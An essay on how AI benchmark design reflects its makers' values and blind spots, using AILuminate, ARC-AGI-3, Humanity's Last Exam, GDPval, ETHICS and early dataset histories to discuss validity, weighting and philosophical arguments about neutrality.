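# What benchmark design reveals about the values and blind spots of AI evaluators

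## What a benchmark is and what its makers must decide

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers share so that they can compare AI systems. Many benchmarks test a skill such as mathematics or programming. Safety benchmarks test whether a system gives dangerous answers, or how well it resists people who try to get them. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and regulators read them too. Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, benchmarks are among the indicators for classifying a model by its systemic risk, as Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues note in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025).

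*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) divides the classic benchmark into four parts: a problem to solve, a standard dataset split into training and test portions, a metric (the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number) and a public ranking. The arrangement dates from the late 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA wanted to know whether the projects it funded were making progress. One of the paper's examples is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that a program has to read. Hardly anyone argues about MNIST's answer key, the list of answers that count as correct, because people mostly agree on what a seven looks like. Safety is harder to test because a benchmark's makers must decide what the word covers before they can write any items, and reasonable people would decide differently.

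Benchmark makers have few common rules to follow. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which NIST, the US standards agency, kept open for comment until March 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, covers neither how to build an evaluation nor how to interpret its results. Benchmark makers must therefore decide a lot for themselves, and some philosophers hold that nobody can make these decisions without making value judgements.

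### One safety test, from idea to headline

AILuminate is a convenient example because its makers wrote down so much of what they did. MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that grew out of a community measuring the speed of AI systems, developed it with the AI Verify Foundation. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. The models it graded date from 2024, so the grades are out of date, but the decisions its makers faced are fairly typical.

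The makers first had to choose a construct, the property they wanted to measure, and they settled on a chatbot's resistance to prompts that invite dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies. A working group, open to all but consisting mainly of researchers and engineers, agreed on 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime and weapons of mass harm to defamation and unqualified professional advice. It left out bias, environmental damage and inaccurate medical advice. Because of the last omission, raters check medical replies for a disclaimer but not for accuracy, and can pass a wrong answer that has a disclaimer or fail a correct one that lacks it.

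The next decision was the task, which is a single prompt and a single reply in American English. The prompts imitate two kinds of user with malicious or vulnerable intent, one naive and one who knows a few simple tricks. Ghosh and colleagues concede that an expert attacker would extract far more unsafe replies than either. In a preliminary study alongside the project, the company PRISM Eval raised the success rate of its attack prompts from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five rounds of automatic adjustment.

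MLCommons bought the prompts for its benchmark from suppliers. It invited six of more than 25 interested organisations to submit full proposals, scored the proposals on five criteria, including cost, and hired three of the organisations. The suppliers invented the prompts because privacy made it nearly impossible to use requests from real people. The official set has 12,000 prompts, which MLCommons keeps secret so that developers cannot tune their systems to them.

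Three human raters each judged a sample of replies as "violating" or "nonviolating", and the majority vote decided each label. Because people cannot read every reply from every system, MLCommons used these labels to train model judges, which are AI models that grade the outputs of other models, and combined several of them into a panel. It tuned the panel to mark as few harmful replies as possible as safe, even though this meant flagging many harmless ones.

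The metric is the percentage of replies that violate the standard:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{unsafe}}}{N_{\text{total}}} \times 100\%$$

Each reply is graded as either violating the standard or not, with no degrees of severity. The number of prompts implicitly sets the weight of each category. Each has 1,000, and the overall score pools them all, so each category counts for one twelfth. A system that fails 120 weapons prompts and nothing else scores 1 per cent, the same as a system whose only failure is leaving the disclaimer off 120 pieces of professional advice.

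A percentage means little to most readers without something to compare it with. MLCommons took the two best-scoring systems among those with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (small models that anyone can download), and used the worse of the two scores as its reference. A system graded "Good" has between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate of violations. If the reference rate is 2 per cent, "Good" covers rates from 1 to 3 per cent. As small models improve, a system can lose its grade without changing. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, which is 0.1 per cent.

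The last decision was what to publish. Ghosh and colleagues wanted a single top-level grade for non-technical people facing yes-or-no questions such as whether to buy a system. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, told AIwire that the aim was a grade "a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with" (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, 2024). MLCommons' results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists four of 15 systems as "Very Good", eight as "Good", two as "Fair" and one as "Poor". The grade also depended on what counted as the system, as Mistral Large earned "Fair" by itself and "Good" with a filter on its output. According to the page, a good grade does not make a system "risk free".

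Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely read yearly survey, says that several frontier models received "Very Good" or "Good" safety ratings "under standard use". It adds that defences weakened under deliberate attack. Although the numbers were reported correctly at every stage, the sentence about ratings leaves out the small reference models and uses "standard use" to describe prompts written in the voice of malicious or vulnerable users.

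### When a score supports a claim

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of a construct. Salaudeen and colleagues separate constructs, such as mathematical reasoning, from criteria, which people can observe directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. If a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is decent evidence that it can do textbook algebra but poor evidence that it reasons like a human expert. It therefore makes little sense to call a benchmark valid without naming the claim its score is supposed to support.

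There is a stricter view. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, follow the psychologist Denny Borsboom, for whom a test is valid only if the construct exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the two views as compatible, and put their own in a formula:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for the added assumptions and I for the inference. Even the narrowest inference, that a model will do about as well on new items of the same kind, assumes that the developer did not train the model on the test items, that the items are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. AILuminate has plenty of prompts and keeps them secret. Its weakest assumption is the one about the population. Three contractors wrote the prompts, so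 the score generalises most safely to other prompts those contractors might have written. Inferring that "this chatbot is safe for the public" takes many more assumptions.

Four forms of validity cover most of the ways such an inference can fail:

- Content validity is coverage of the whole domain. In an example from *BenchBrowser* (2026), the available items on writing programming functions are mostly in Python, so a high score is weak evidence about other languages.
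- Convergent validity is agreement with other tests of the same construct. If two tests of refusal rank the same ten models in very different orders, they are probably measuring different things.
- Predictive validity is success in forecasting an outside outcome. A commonsense benchmark has it if the models with higher scores also do better on practical tasks that need common sense, which is the question behind *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026).
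- Ecological validity is resemblance between the test and real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers, in a body of more than 300,000 real interactions.

Authors sort these forms differently. Salaudeen and colleagues put predictive validity under a separate heading, criterion validity, while *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats all four as aspects of construct validity. The survey also separates validity from reliability, because a benchmark can return the same score every time and still miss much of its construct. No one can calculate validity from the scores alone. As Truong and Koyejo explain in *AI Measurement Science*, quite different underlying causes can produce the same pattern of right and wrong answers, so the case for validity needs several kinds of evidence.

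### The same scores, two winners

Weights deserve a closer look, because they can change a result after all the testing is over. Suppose two models take three tasks.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Equal weights | Weights of 60, 20 and 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 50 | 66.7 | 76 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With equal weights, B leads by 70 to 66.7. If the benchmark's makers judge the first task more important and give it 60 per cent of the weight, with 20 per cent for each of the others, A scores 54 + 12 + 10 = 76 and leads by six points, although no measurement has changed. If the other two tasks share the remaining weight equally, A takes the lead when the first task's weight passes three sevenths, or about 43 per cent.

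Equal weighting is still a judgment about how much each test should count. It is the default in well-known suites such as GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, according to *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026). Lin and Lin (2026) point out in *Balance of Benchmarks* that equal weighting gives closely related tests more influence as their number grows. If makers add a near-copy of Task 1 to the table and both models repeat their scores on it, A's plain average rises to 72.5 while B's stays at 70, so equal weights now favour A. The choice of categories affects weights in a similar way. AILuminate has separate categories for violent, nonviolent and sex-related crimes, but only one for financial, medical, legal and electoral advice. A different but equally sensible division would have produced different weights.

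METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, groups related tasks into families. Counting every task equally would give a family of 100 tasks 100 times the influence of a family of one, while counting every family equally would give them the same influence. METR takes a middle course by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, which gives the larger family ten times the influence. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), choosing weights amounts to choosing which population of problems to average over. That choice cannot be neutral, although some choices are defensible.

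The weights a benchmark gives its components can change which system ranks first. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), a test of AI research assistants, the top two systems are 1.18 points apart under the official weights and swap places under equal weights. Rankings were more stable in *HandWorldBench* (2026), a test of models that simulate hands at work. When its makers let the weight of each of six categories vary between one twelfth and one quarter, 47 of the 55 pairwise orderings held and the overall leader stayed first. However, changing the weights did produce a new leader on the subset of simulated tasks. Rankings are most sensitive to weights where models have close scores or uneven strengths.

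### Working back from a choice to a reason

A benchmark's design can reflect its makers' values, meaning their judgements about what matters. But people also make design choices because money or time ran short, because certain data were at hand, because an earlier test did it that way, or by mistake. AILuminate, for example, counts a missing disclaimer as heavily as help with a weapon. Its makers may consider the two equally bad, or they may have weighted them equally for one of these other reasons.

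*The social construction of datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) draws on interviews with 18 creators of machine-learning datasets, some for benchmarks and some for training. A creator of the IKEA Assembly dataset had wanted a balance of men and women, but with limited time and budget the team kept everything it had already collected, and most of the people in the dataset are men. YFCC, a large collection of online media, could be published because the uploaders had attached permissive licences. A creator of TweetEval said the team did not check most of its component datasets for bias because other people had already published them.

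The explanations overlap, which makes the inference hard. The team behind C4, a collection of web text for training, wanted to filter out pornography and imitated others by borrowing an existing list of obscene words. A creator explained that editing the list would have meant "putting our own beliefs" into it, so the choice also reflected a value, something like neutrality. It was a mistake as well, because the filter removed health material for LGBTQI+ communities, and a creator called it "very poor and boneheaded" for its purpose. Budgets and values mix too. Lack of money explains why the IKEA team had to give something up, but not why it gave up gender balance.

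Stated reasons are the easiest evidence to get, but authors have motives to trim them. One creator told Orr and Crawford that reviewers copy a paper's admitted limitations into their rejections. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, Scheuerman, Denton and Hanna (2021) studied the documentation of 113 computer-vision datasets and treated omissions as well as content as evidence of what the authors valued. They concluded that the field prizes efficiency over care and universality over context. They acknowledge that vision researchers might not describe their own values that way. A short paper can also leave things out for lack of space.

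A rejected alternative is better evidence of values, particularly if it would have cost the same. MLCommons considered several rules for combining its model judges' labels, and gave priority to repeatable results and to letting the fewest harmful replies through as safe. Budget hardly explains that preference, since the rules differed only in how they combined labels. It seems to reflect a the view that missing a harm is worse than raising a false alarm. Shortage of money is also a poor explanation for equal weights, because recalculating a score after the judges have finished costs almost nothing, though habit remains a good one. The choice of suppliers is harder to interpret because cost was one of five criteria, and an outsider cannot tell how much it counted without the individual scores.

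When many benchmark makers make the same choice, it is unlikely to be an isolated mistake. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 143 of 210 safety benchmarks, or 68 per cent, rely on single exchanges with a model. Their makers may think long conversations matter less, but short exchanges also take less computing power. Even critics of benchmarks leave out long conversations for this reason. When Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) assembled 56 benchmarks to examine their validity in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, they excluded every test with longer conversations to save computing power. A shared choice is therefore stronger evidence of a shared value when teams with the resources to do otherwise also make it.

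Finally, how makers respond to a reported flaw can be evidence of their values. After Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen found slurs and misogynistic terms among the labels for people in ImageNet, a large image dataset, its creators removed some of the categories. TinyImages, where another audit found similar labels, is no longer online. Both datasets took their categories from WordNet, an existing database of English words, and the corrections suggest careless borrowing more than endorsement. A maker who keeps and defends a criticized feature gives better grounds for inferring a value. Inaction is ambiguous. The only person technically able to produce Common Crawl, a vast archive of web pages, told Orr and Crawford that he works on improving future crawls and leaves the old ones as they are. MLCommons omitted bias, which Ghosh and colleagues call a challenging hazard, from version 1.0 of AILuminate,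 but it supported a study on adding it, beginning with gender stereotypes attested in English-speaking US settings. The omission therefore seems to reflect difficulty more than indifference, although the order in which people take up difficult work is also some evidence of their priorities.

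## Philosophical arguments that benchmarks cannot be free of values

Some philosophers think a benchmark would contain value judgements even if its makers had unlimited money and made no mistakes. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, argue for this by comparing benchmarks with IQ tests. They accept that all scientists rely on epistemic values, such as accuracy and simplicity, which help people reach the truth, but they argue that evaluators must also rely on ethical values. They define these very broadly, as views about which actions are worth taking and which outcomes are worth bringing about.

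### Intelligence describes and praises

Their argument starts from the idea of a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Someone who calls a colleague open-minded, for example, is reporting how he treats new evidence and also praising him for it, whereas "tall" only describes and "good" only evaluates. Health and intelligence are also thick concepts. When we call one person or machine more intelligent than another, we make a claim about its abilities and also rate it higher.

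Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that observation alone cannot settle which abilities belong to intelligence, because counting an ability as part of intelligence means treating it as worth having. People in different cultures disagree about which abilities count, and so do experts within the same culture. Benchmark makers face the same problem. They cannot test every task, since the number of possible tasks is enormous and may be infinite, so they must ask which abilities they want AI systems to have.

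Some psychologists hope to escape by turning intelligence into a technical term. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 Charles Spearman attributed this to a hidden general factor, which psychologists call g. In the simplest version of the model, person i's score on task j is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + s_{ij}$$

Here g is the person's general factor, λ is how strongly the task depends on g, and s is everything specific to that person and task, including luck. The analyst estimates λ from the correlations between tasks, so this definition of intelligence seems to contain no one's preferences, since no one has to decide by hand how much vocabulary should count relative to visual puzzles.

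An analyst can estimate g, the shared factor, only from tasks that somebody has put in the test. If most are vocabulary tasks, g will lean towards verbal skill. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li add that g covers only the most general level of what psychologists study. It accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores. More specific families of abilities, such as working memory, sit below it, and psychologists still dispute their number and names.

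A defender of g could answer that large, varied sets of tasks yield much the same factor. That would address the worry about vocabulary, but every such set would still consist of tasks that people can do and think worth testing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) compares intelligence to physical fitness. If a statistician tested people on running, swimming and throwing, the results would correlate, and she could extract a general fitness factor. The fittest person by that measure would still not survive on the surface of Venus. Although he proposes an intelligence test in the same paper, Chollet concludes that a "valid" measure of intelligence makes sense only relative to human values.

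### Validity and the cost of being wrong

Choosing a standard of validity involves values too. Psychologists defend IQ tests by showing that scores predict health, schooling and jobs, and they look at those outcomes because people care about them. A benchmark with predictive validity also needs something to predict. The makers of a coding benchmark might try to predict how quickly programmers finish work with a model's help, or how many security holes they leave. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that choosing between such targets, or trading one form of validity against another, requires deciding what the test is for.

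They also rely on the argument from inductive risk, according to which people should demand stronger evidence for a claim when being wrong about it would do more harm. Suppose that, given the test results, a model has probability p of being unsafe. Releasing an unsafe model would cost C<sub>miss</sub>, and holding back a safe one would cost C<sub>alarm</sub>. Releasing it has the lower expected cost only if

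$$p < \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 per cent. Two evaluators can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether to call the model safe. They cannot determine by experiment how bad each mistake would be, because that depends on what they think matters.

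Evaluators could try to avoid this problem by reporting p and leaving the threshold to regulators or buyers, and often they should. But they face smaller versions of the same problem before they have any probability to report. MLCommons, for example, was already weighing false alarms against misses when it tuned its model judges to err towards false alarms. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li think scientists ought to consider the social consequences of error when they set standards of evidence, so they do not regard such weighing as a lapse.

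Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li last connect benchmarks to values through path dependence, in which early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt. If a school gives fewer resources to pupils with low IQ scores, those pupils will probably do worse later, and the test will seem to have predicted it. Similarly, when researchers invest in AI models that do well on popular benchmarks and engineers build software and hardware to suit them, other types of model can fall further behind. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, a well-known language benchmark, involve matching sequences of text, which suits transformers, the design behind most current language models. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li ask how much this helped transformers become dominant. Nobody can rerun the past decade to find out, so this part of their argument rests more on a plausible mechanism than on evidence. It also concerns a benchmark's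 effects, which its makers may never have wanted.

### Can a test be general?

GLUE's makers presented it as a test of general language understanding, and ImageNet's makers said their images gave the most comprehensive coverage of the visual world. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) reject such claims altogether in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. Their title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Muppet, visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

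They think the contents of these benchmarks are about as haphazard. GLUE's makers informally surveyed their colleagues, collected 30 proposals and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds, such as licensing, awkward file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The final set had two tasks on single sentences, two on similarity and paraphrase, and four on inference. None covers pragmatics, the study of how context changes what a speaker means. SuperGLUE, the harder successor, added question answering and a task on working out what a pronoun refers to, but it too consists of written English. In the 2011 version of ImageNet, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States, against about 1 per cent each from China and India. Other researchers found that searching in Hindi would have produced very different images of a wedding, and even of "spice".

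Raji and colleagues also object to averaging over such collections. They cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80 per cent accuracy may be good enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. An average gives a point gained on either task the same weight. Companies then base broader claims on the average, as Microsoft did in 2021 when it called its model's success on SuperGLUE "an important milestone toward general AI".

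The museum comparison proves less than it seems to, because a test does not have to contain everything. Pollsters can estimate how a country will vote by asking a thousand people, but only because they know roughly who the voters are, and nobody has a list of the tasks that make up language understanding. The main problem with GLUE is therefore how its makers chose the tasks, and adding more tasks chosen the same way would not solve it. Models have become far more versatile since 2021, so it is less fanciful to speak of their general ability, but that does not make any particular collection of tasks a fair sample of it. Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks and investigating broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

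### Three tests, three ideas of intelligence

Without an agreed list of tasks, test makers have to decide for themselves what matters. ARC, Humanity's Last Exam and GDPval are prominent tests whose makers decided quite differently.

ARC grew out of Chollet's objection to judging machines by skill alone. He argues that developers can make a program skilled at a task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. A person who plays superb chess must have learned it using abilities that are useful for much else, but a chess program may only be able to play chess. He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what the system already knew, how much practice it had and how unfamiliar the tasks were.

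*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the newest version of the test. It consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to work out the goal as well as the rules. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here a is the number of moves the AI takes and h is the number a fairly strong human player needed. An AI that takes twice as many moves as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Without the square, they would score 50 and 10 per cent. The human results don't require the square; the makers added it to separate near-human play more sharply from wasteful play. They also use moves to stand in for data, time, computing power and risk, which they call an "opinionated decision".

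ARC-AGI-3 rewards a player for learning an unfamiliar game in few moves. Thinking longer between moves does not lower a model's score, although the leaderboard shows the cost of each run separately. The makers ban letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go", so knowledge and language skills earn nothing directly. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles. The Foundation's experience with earlier versions of the benchmark gives this warning some support. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used ARC's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt had not mentioned it, which suggests that its training data included plenty of ARC material. For the third version, the Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

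Benchmark makers who have fixed the games and the formula still have to decide what counts as the player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game and lets it keep notes. With OpenAI's harness it scored 99.9 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. By December a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 per cent, again with a special set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The Foundation had planned in April to use no harness for official scores, because it held that a generally intelligent system would not need task-specific help. People who count notes and tools as part of a system's intelligence will prefer the 99.9 per cent score.

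Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025, rewards the kind of learning that ARC is designed to exclude. It has 2,500 questions by specialists in more than a hundred subjects, from ancient languages to advanced mathematics. The makers kept only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. Each question has a single checkable answer, though auditors have since disputed some of the answers. The exam gives no credit for finding a question worth asking, running an experiment or explaining the answer to someone else. Its makers cautioned that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research.

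OpenAI's GDPval, also from 2025, defines ability as the capacity to do useful work. OpenAI selected 44 mostly desk-based occupations with large total wage bills from the sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Experienced professionals wrote tasks from their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a care plan, and other professionals compared a model's product with a human's without knowing which was which. This rewards polished documents that an employer would pay for. It leaves out manual work and unpaid care, and the original version also left out the conversations in which a worker finds out what a client wants. Choosing occupations by their wage bills means that the labour market determines which abilities count.

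The three tests would probably rank people differently too. A bright ten-year-old might beat a classics professor at ARC's games but do much worse on the exam, and both might do poorly in an accounts office. A developer that can choose among several definitions of intelligence can advertise the one its model meets. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work, but when it announced Astra, it highlighted a score of 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and reported no GDPval result, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes article.

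### Scoring morality

Tests of moral judgement are the hardest case, because their answer keys consist of value judgements. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether a language model can predict common moral judgements. The examples cover justice, duty, virtue, utilitarianism and everyday morality. For instance, the model has to decide whether an excuse for not walking someone's dog is reasonable, or which of two events is more pleasant.

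Most of the scenarios came from English-speaking workers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, whom the team hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid piecework. Other workers then relabelled the items. The team kept an item on justice, duty or everyday morality if at least four of five workers agreed, and an item on character traits only if all three workers who labelled it agreed. It kept a ranking of pleasant events only if a majority of seven workers agreed with the whole order. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The team kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones. It also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, because it wanted clear-cut cases.

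Workers in India relabelled the short everyday items, and their majority verdicts matched 93.9 per cent of the existing labels. Hendrycks and colleagues suspect that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings. But the Indian workers saw only items that had already passed the filter, so the figure does not measure how far Indians and Americans agree about morality in general.

The filter could also let disputed items through. If the public were evenly split on an item, at least four of five randomly chosen raters would still agree 37.5 per cent of the time. Such items were probably rare, since the writers had instructions to produce clear cases and the team rechecked the ordinary test set. But any that got through are labelled just as definitely as clear cases like "I kicked my dog".

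In *Is ETHICS about ethics?* (2024), Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, both trained as academic philosophers, argue that the benchmark's makers misunderstood the moral theories. The items on duty test whether a model recognises rules, but some utilitarians also follow rules, choosing the ones with the best consequences, so a model's answers cannot show which theory it is applying. The items on utilitarianism cover only pleasantness, although many utilitarians care about more than pleasure. The two philosophers also relabelled 100 items from each of three categories, and disagreed with the workers on 19 per cent of the pairs of pleasant and unpleasant events. This figure is weaker evidence than the conceptual argument, because the margin of error for 100 pairs is about eight percentage points either way and philosophers have no special authority on what a typical American finds pleasant.

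LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, go further and argue that no benchmark can show a system to be ethical. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare, but most of their argument also applies to ETHICS. They point out that such data describe what people think, which is not enough to infer what a machine ought to do. Matching the answers shows only that a model agrees, on average, with the people who gave them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the same gap between "is" and "ought" but class their labels as knowledge of what should be.

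LaCroix and Luccioni also say that a moral answer key presupposes moral realism, the view that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks. Many philosophers reject realism. Some hold that moral statements express feelings, and others that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni add that even if realism is true, there are endless rare situations, and a model may behave badly in one that no test maker foresaw. They separately object to using moral dilemmas as test items, because philosophers design dilemmas to have no right answer. ETHICS avoids this problem by leaving dilemmas out, but this omits the cases in which people most need moral guidance.

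The argument about rare situations applies to every test, including a driving test. It shows that a pass is not proof, but not that a pass is worthless. The argument about realism shows that a benchmark's makers may have made a controversial assumption, but that assumption could still be true. The objection about whose opinions the labels record is harder to answer. If there are moral facts, four workers out of five may be wrong about them, and if there are none, the labels are only opinions. A benchmark can still test whether a model predicts what most English-speaking workers would say about uncontroversial cases. Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger models tend to be better at this, but predicting a moral judgement is not the same as acting on it. LaCroix and Luccioni would prefer researchers to talk about values rather than ethics, because researchers would then have to say whose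 values they meant.

### Does every choice express an ethical value?

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li define values so broadly that benchmarks are almost bound to involve them. If a value is any view about what is worth doing, then everyone who acts on purpose acts on a value, including a benchmark maker who picks a dataset because it is free. The thesis is true under this definition, but an outsider can learn very little from it about the maker's ethics.

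Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li cite Raji and colleagues' account of GLUE to support their argument, but Raji and colleagues report that GLUE's makers chose tasks mainly for convenience. If a task was kept because its licence was simple, its inclusion is poor evidence that anyone considered it socially important. Cost similarly shaped ARC-AGI-3, whose makers stop a model once it has used five times the typical human number of moves on a level, because testing a frontier model in full would cost tens of thousands of dollars. This cutoff reflects a wish to save money, which is a value of a sort but hardly a view about intelligence.

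A more careful version of the thesis would separate the effects of a choice from the chooser's reasons. A model trained on ImageNet could misread Indian weddings even if the dataset's makers had no preference for American ones. If they could have foreseen the harm, they had a duty to consider it and can be blamed for failing to, but that failure would be carelessness, which does not reveal a preference. The argument that values *should* guide benchmark design is therefore stronger than the claim that every existing design expresses them.

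A defender of neutrality might also try to remove the praise from the thick concept. The ARC Prize Foundation could drop the word "intelligence" and report only how many moves a model needed, compared with a human, on 55 unfamiliar games. That would be a plain description, but it would give most people no reason to care about the result, and the praise would return as soon as somebody called the winner smarter. The same thing happens when people discuss g outside statistics journals. Values matter less for thinner constructs, such as the share of words that a transcription program gets wrong, although someone must still choose whose speech to transcribe.

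Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li themselves defend a limited kind of neutrality. In their view, ethical values may guide the choice of tasks, the standard of validity and the decision to reinforce or resist a dominant line of research, but after that only epistemic values should decide what the results show. Critics and admirers of OpenAI must accept the same count of Astra's moves, and 62.7 and 99.9 per cent are both objective results for their set-ups. This division works well when a computer counts moves, but less well when people have to decide whether an ambiguous reply is harmful, because they must then weigh false alarms against misses while measuring.

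Evaluators who cannot avoid such choices can at least publish them. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) introduced HELM, a benchmark from Stanford University. Its makers first laid out a general scheme of possible tests, then marked the ones they had carried out. Each test scenario combines a task, a domain and a language. The first version had 16 core scenarios and seven categories of metric, so that considerations such as fairness would appear alongside accuracy, and the paper included a section on missing tests that deserved priority. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend HELM as an example of how to handle values when choosing tasks. Someone who needs a model for a language that HELM does not cover can see that its scores do not apply, which is much harder with a benchmark presented as a measure of general language understanding. A published omission is no longer a blind spot,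 but it may still be unjustified, and HELM's makers could list only the gaps they had noticed.

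## Histories of how datasets became standards

HELM came with a published list of its own gaps. In 1963, W. H. Highleyman of Bell Labs likewise warned colleagues that the collection of handwritten characters he was offering them was incomplete, but they adopted it as a standard anyway. *Bringing the People Back In* (Denton, Hanna and colleagues, 2020) called for histories of such datasets. It argued that researchers had found plenty of bias in what datasets contain but had paid much less attention to how and why people made them. Historians can sometimes recover reasons that the official documentation leaves out, such as a rejected grant application or a funder's loss of patience.

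### Fifty people's handwriting

In the late 1950s several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting. Each tested its method on its own samples, so nobody could tell whose method was best. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and his colleague L. A. Kamentsky built a scanner that recorded handwritten symbols on punched cards. They asked 50 people to write the 26 letters and ten digits, which gave them 1,800 characters.

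Bledsoe and Browning had reported that their method recognised 78.4 per cent of hand-printed characters. When Highleyman and Kamentsky repeated the method on their own collection, it recognised 19.6 per cent. Guessing would have given about 3 per cent, so the method had some merit, but far less than its inventors' figure suggested. The new characters may have been unusually hard, so 19.6 per cent was not necessarily the fairer figure, but the comparison shows that an accuracy figure means little without the data behind it.

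Bledsoe later trained his program on characters from 40 of the writers and tested it on characters from the other ten. Orr and Kang think this was probably the first recorded split between training and test data. The ten test writers supplied only 360 characters, so a method that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. The true uncertainty was larger, because one person's letters tend to resemble each other.

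Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. Since other laboratories were already using it, he wrote, it might serve as an "unintended, incomplete, yet interesting, available and temporary standard". He thought a formal standard should be better planned and more complete. According to Orr and Kang, once researchers had a common yardstick, they came to overlook these limits and treat accuracy on his characters as a measure of a method's general ability. The dataset became popular because it was available and cost almost nothing, even though its maker did not think 50 writers were enough.

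### DARPA loses patience

DARPA could not tell whether the AI research it funded was achieving anything. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior executive at Bell Labs, had compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, but DARPA kept giving leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work. A history commissioned by DARPA, quoted in Koch and Peterson's *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), says they judged it at meetings by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

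In 1985, after years of inflated promises, the programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition. Every team would attempt the same task, DARPA would score them on data they had not seen, and the winner would get the grant. All teams would have to share their methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, on transcribing speech. A team from Carnegie Mellon University entered a system built on hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a statistical model of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". BBN won narrowly. The following year five more teams joined, and the statistical model won easily. This arrangement, with NIST as the neutral examiner, became the Common Task Framework.

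The contest scored systems by the share of words they transcribed correctly, so every word counted equally. Dropping "not" from an order lowered a system's score no more than dropping "the". Koch and Peterson report that people knew the measure was crude, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had not. The measure could not show whether anyone understood why a system worked. DARPA also chose the tasks, so a researcher whose problem had no obvious military or commercial use had no contest to enter.

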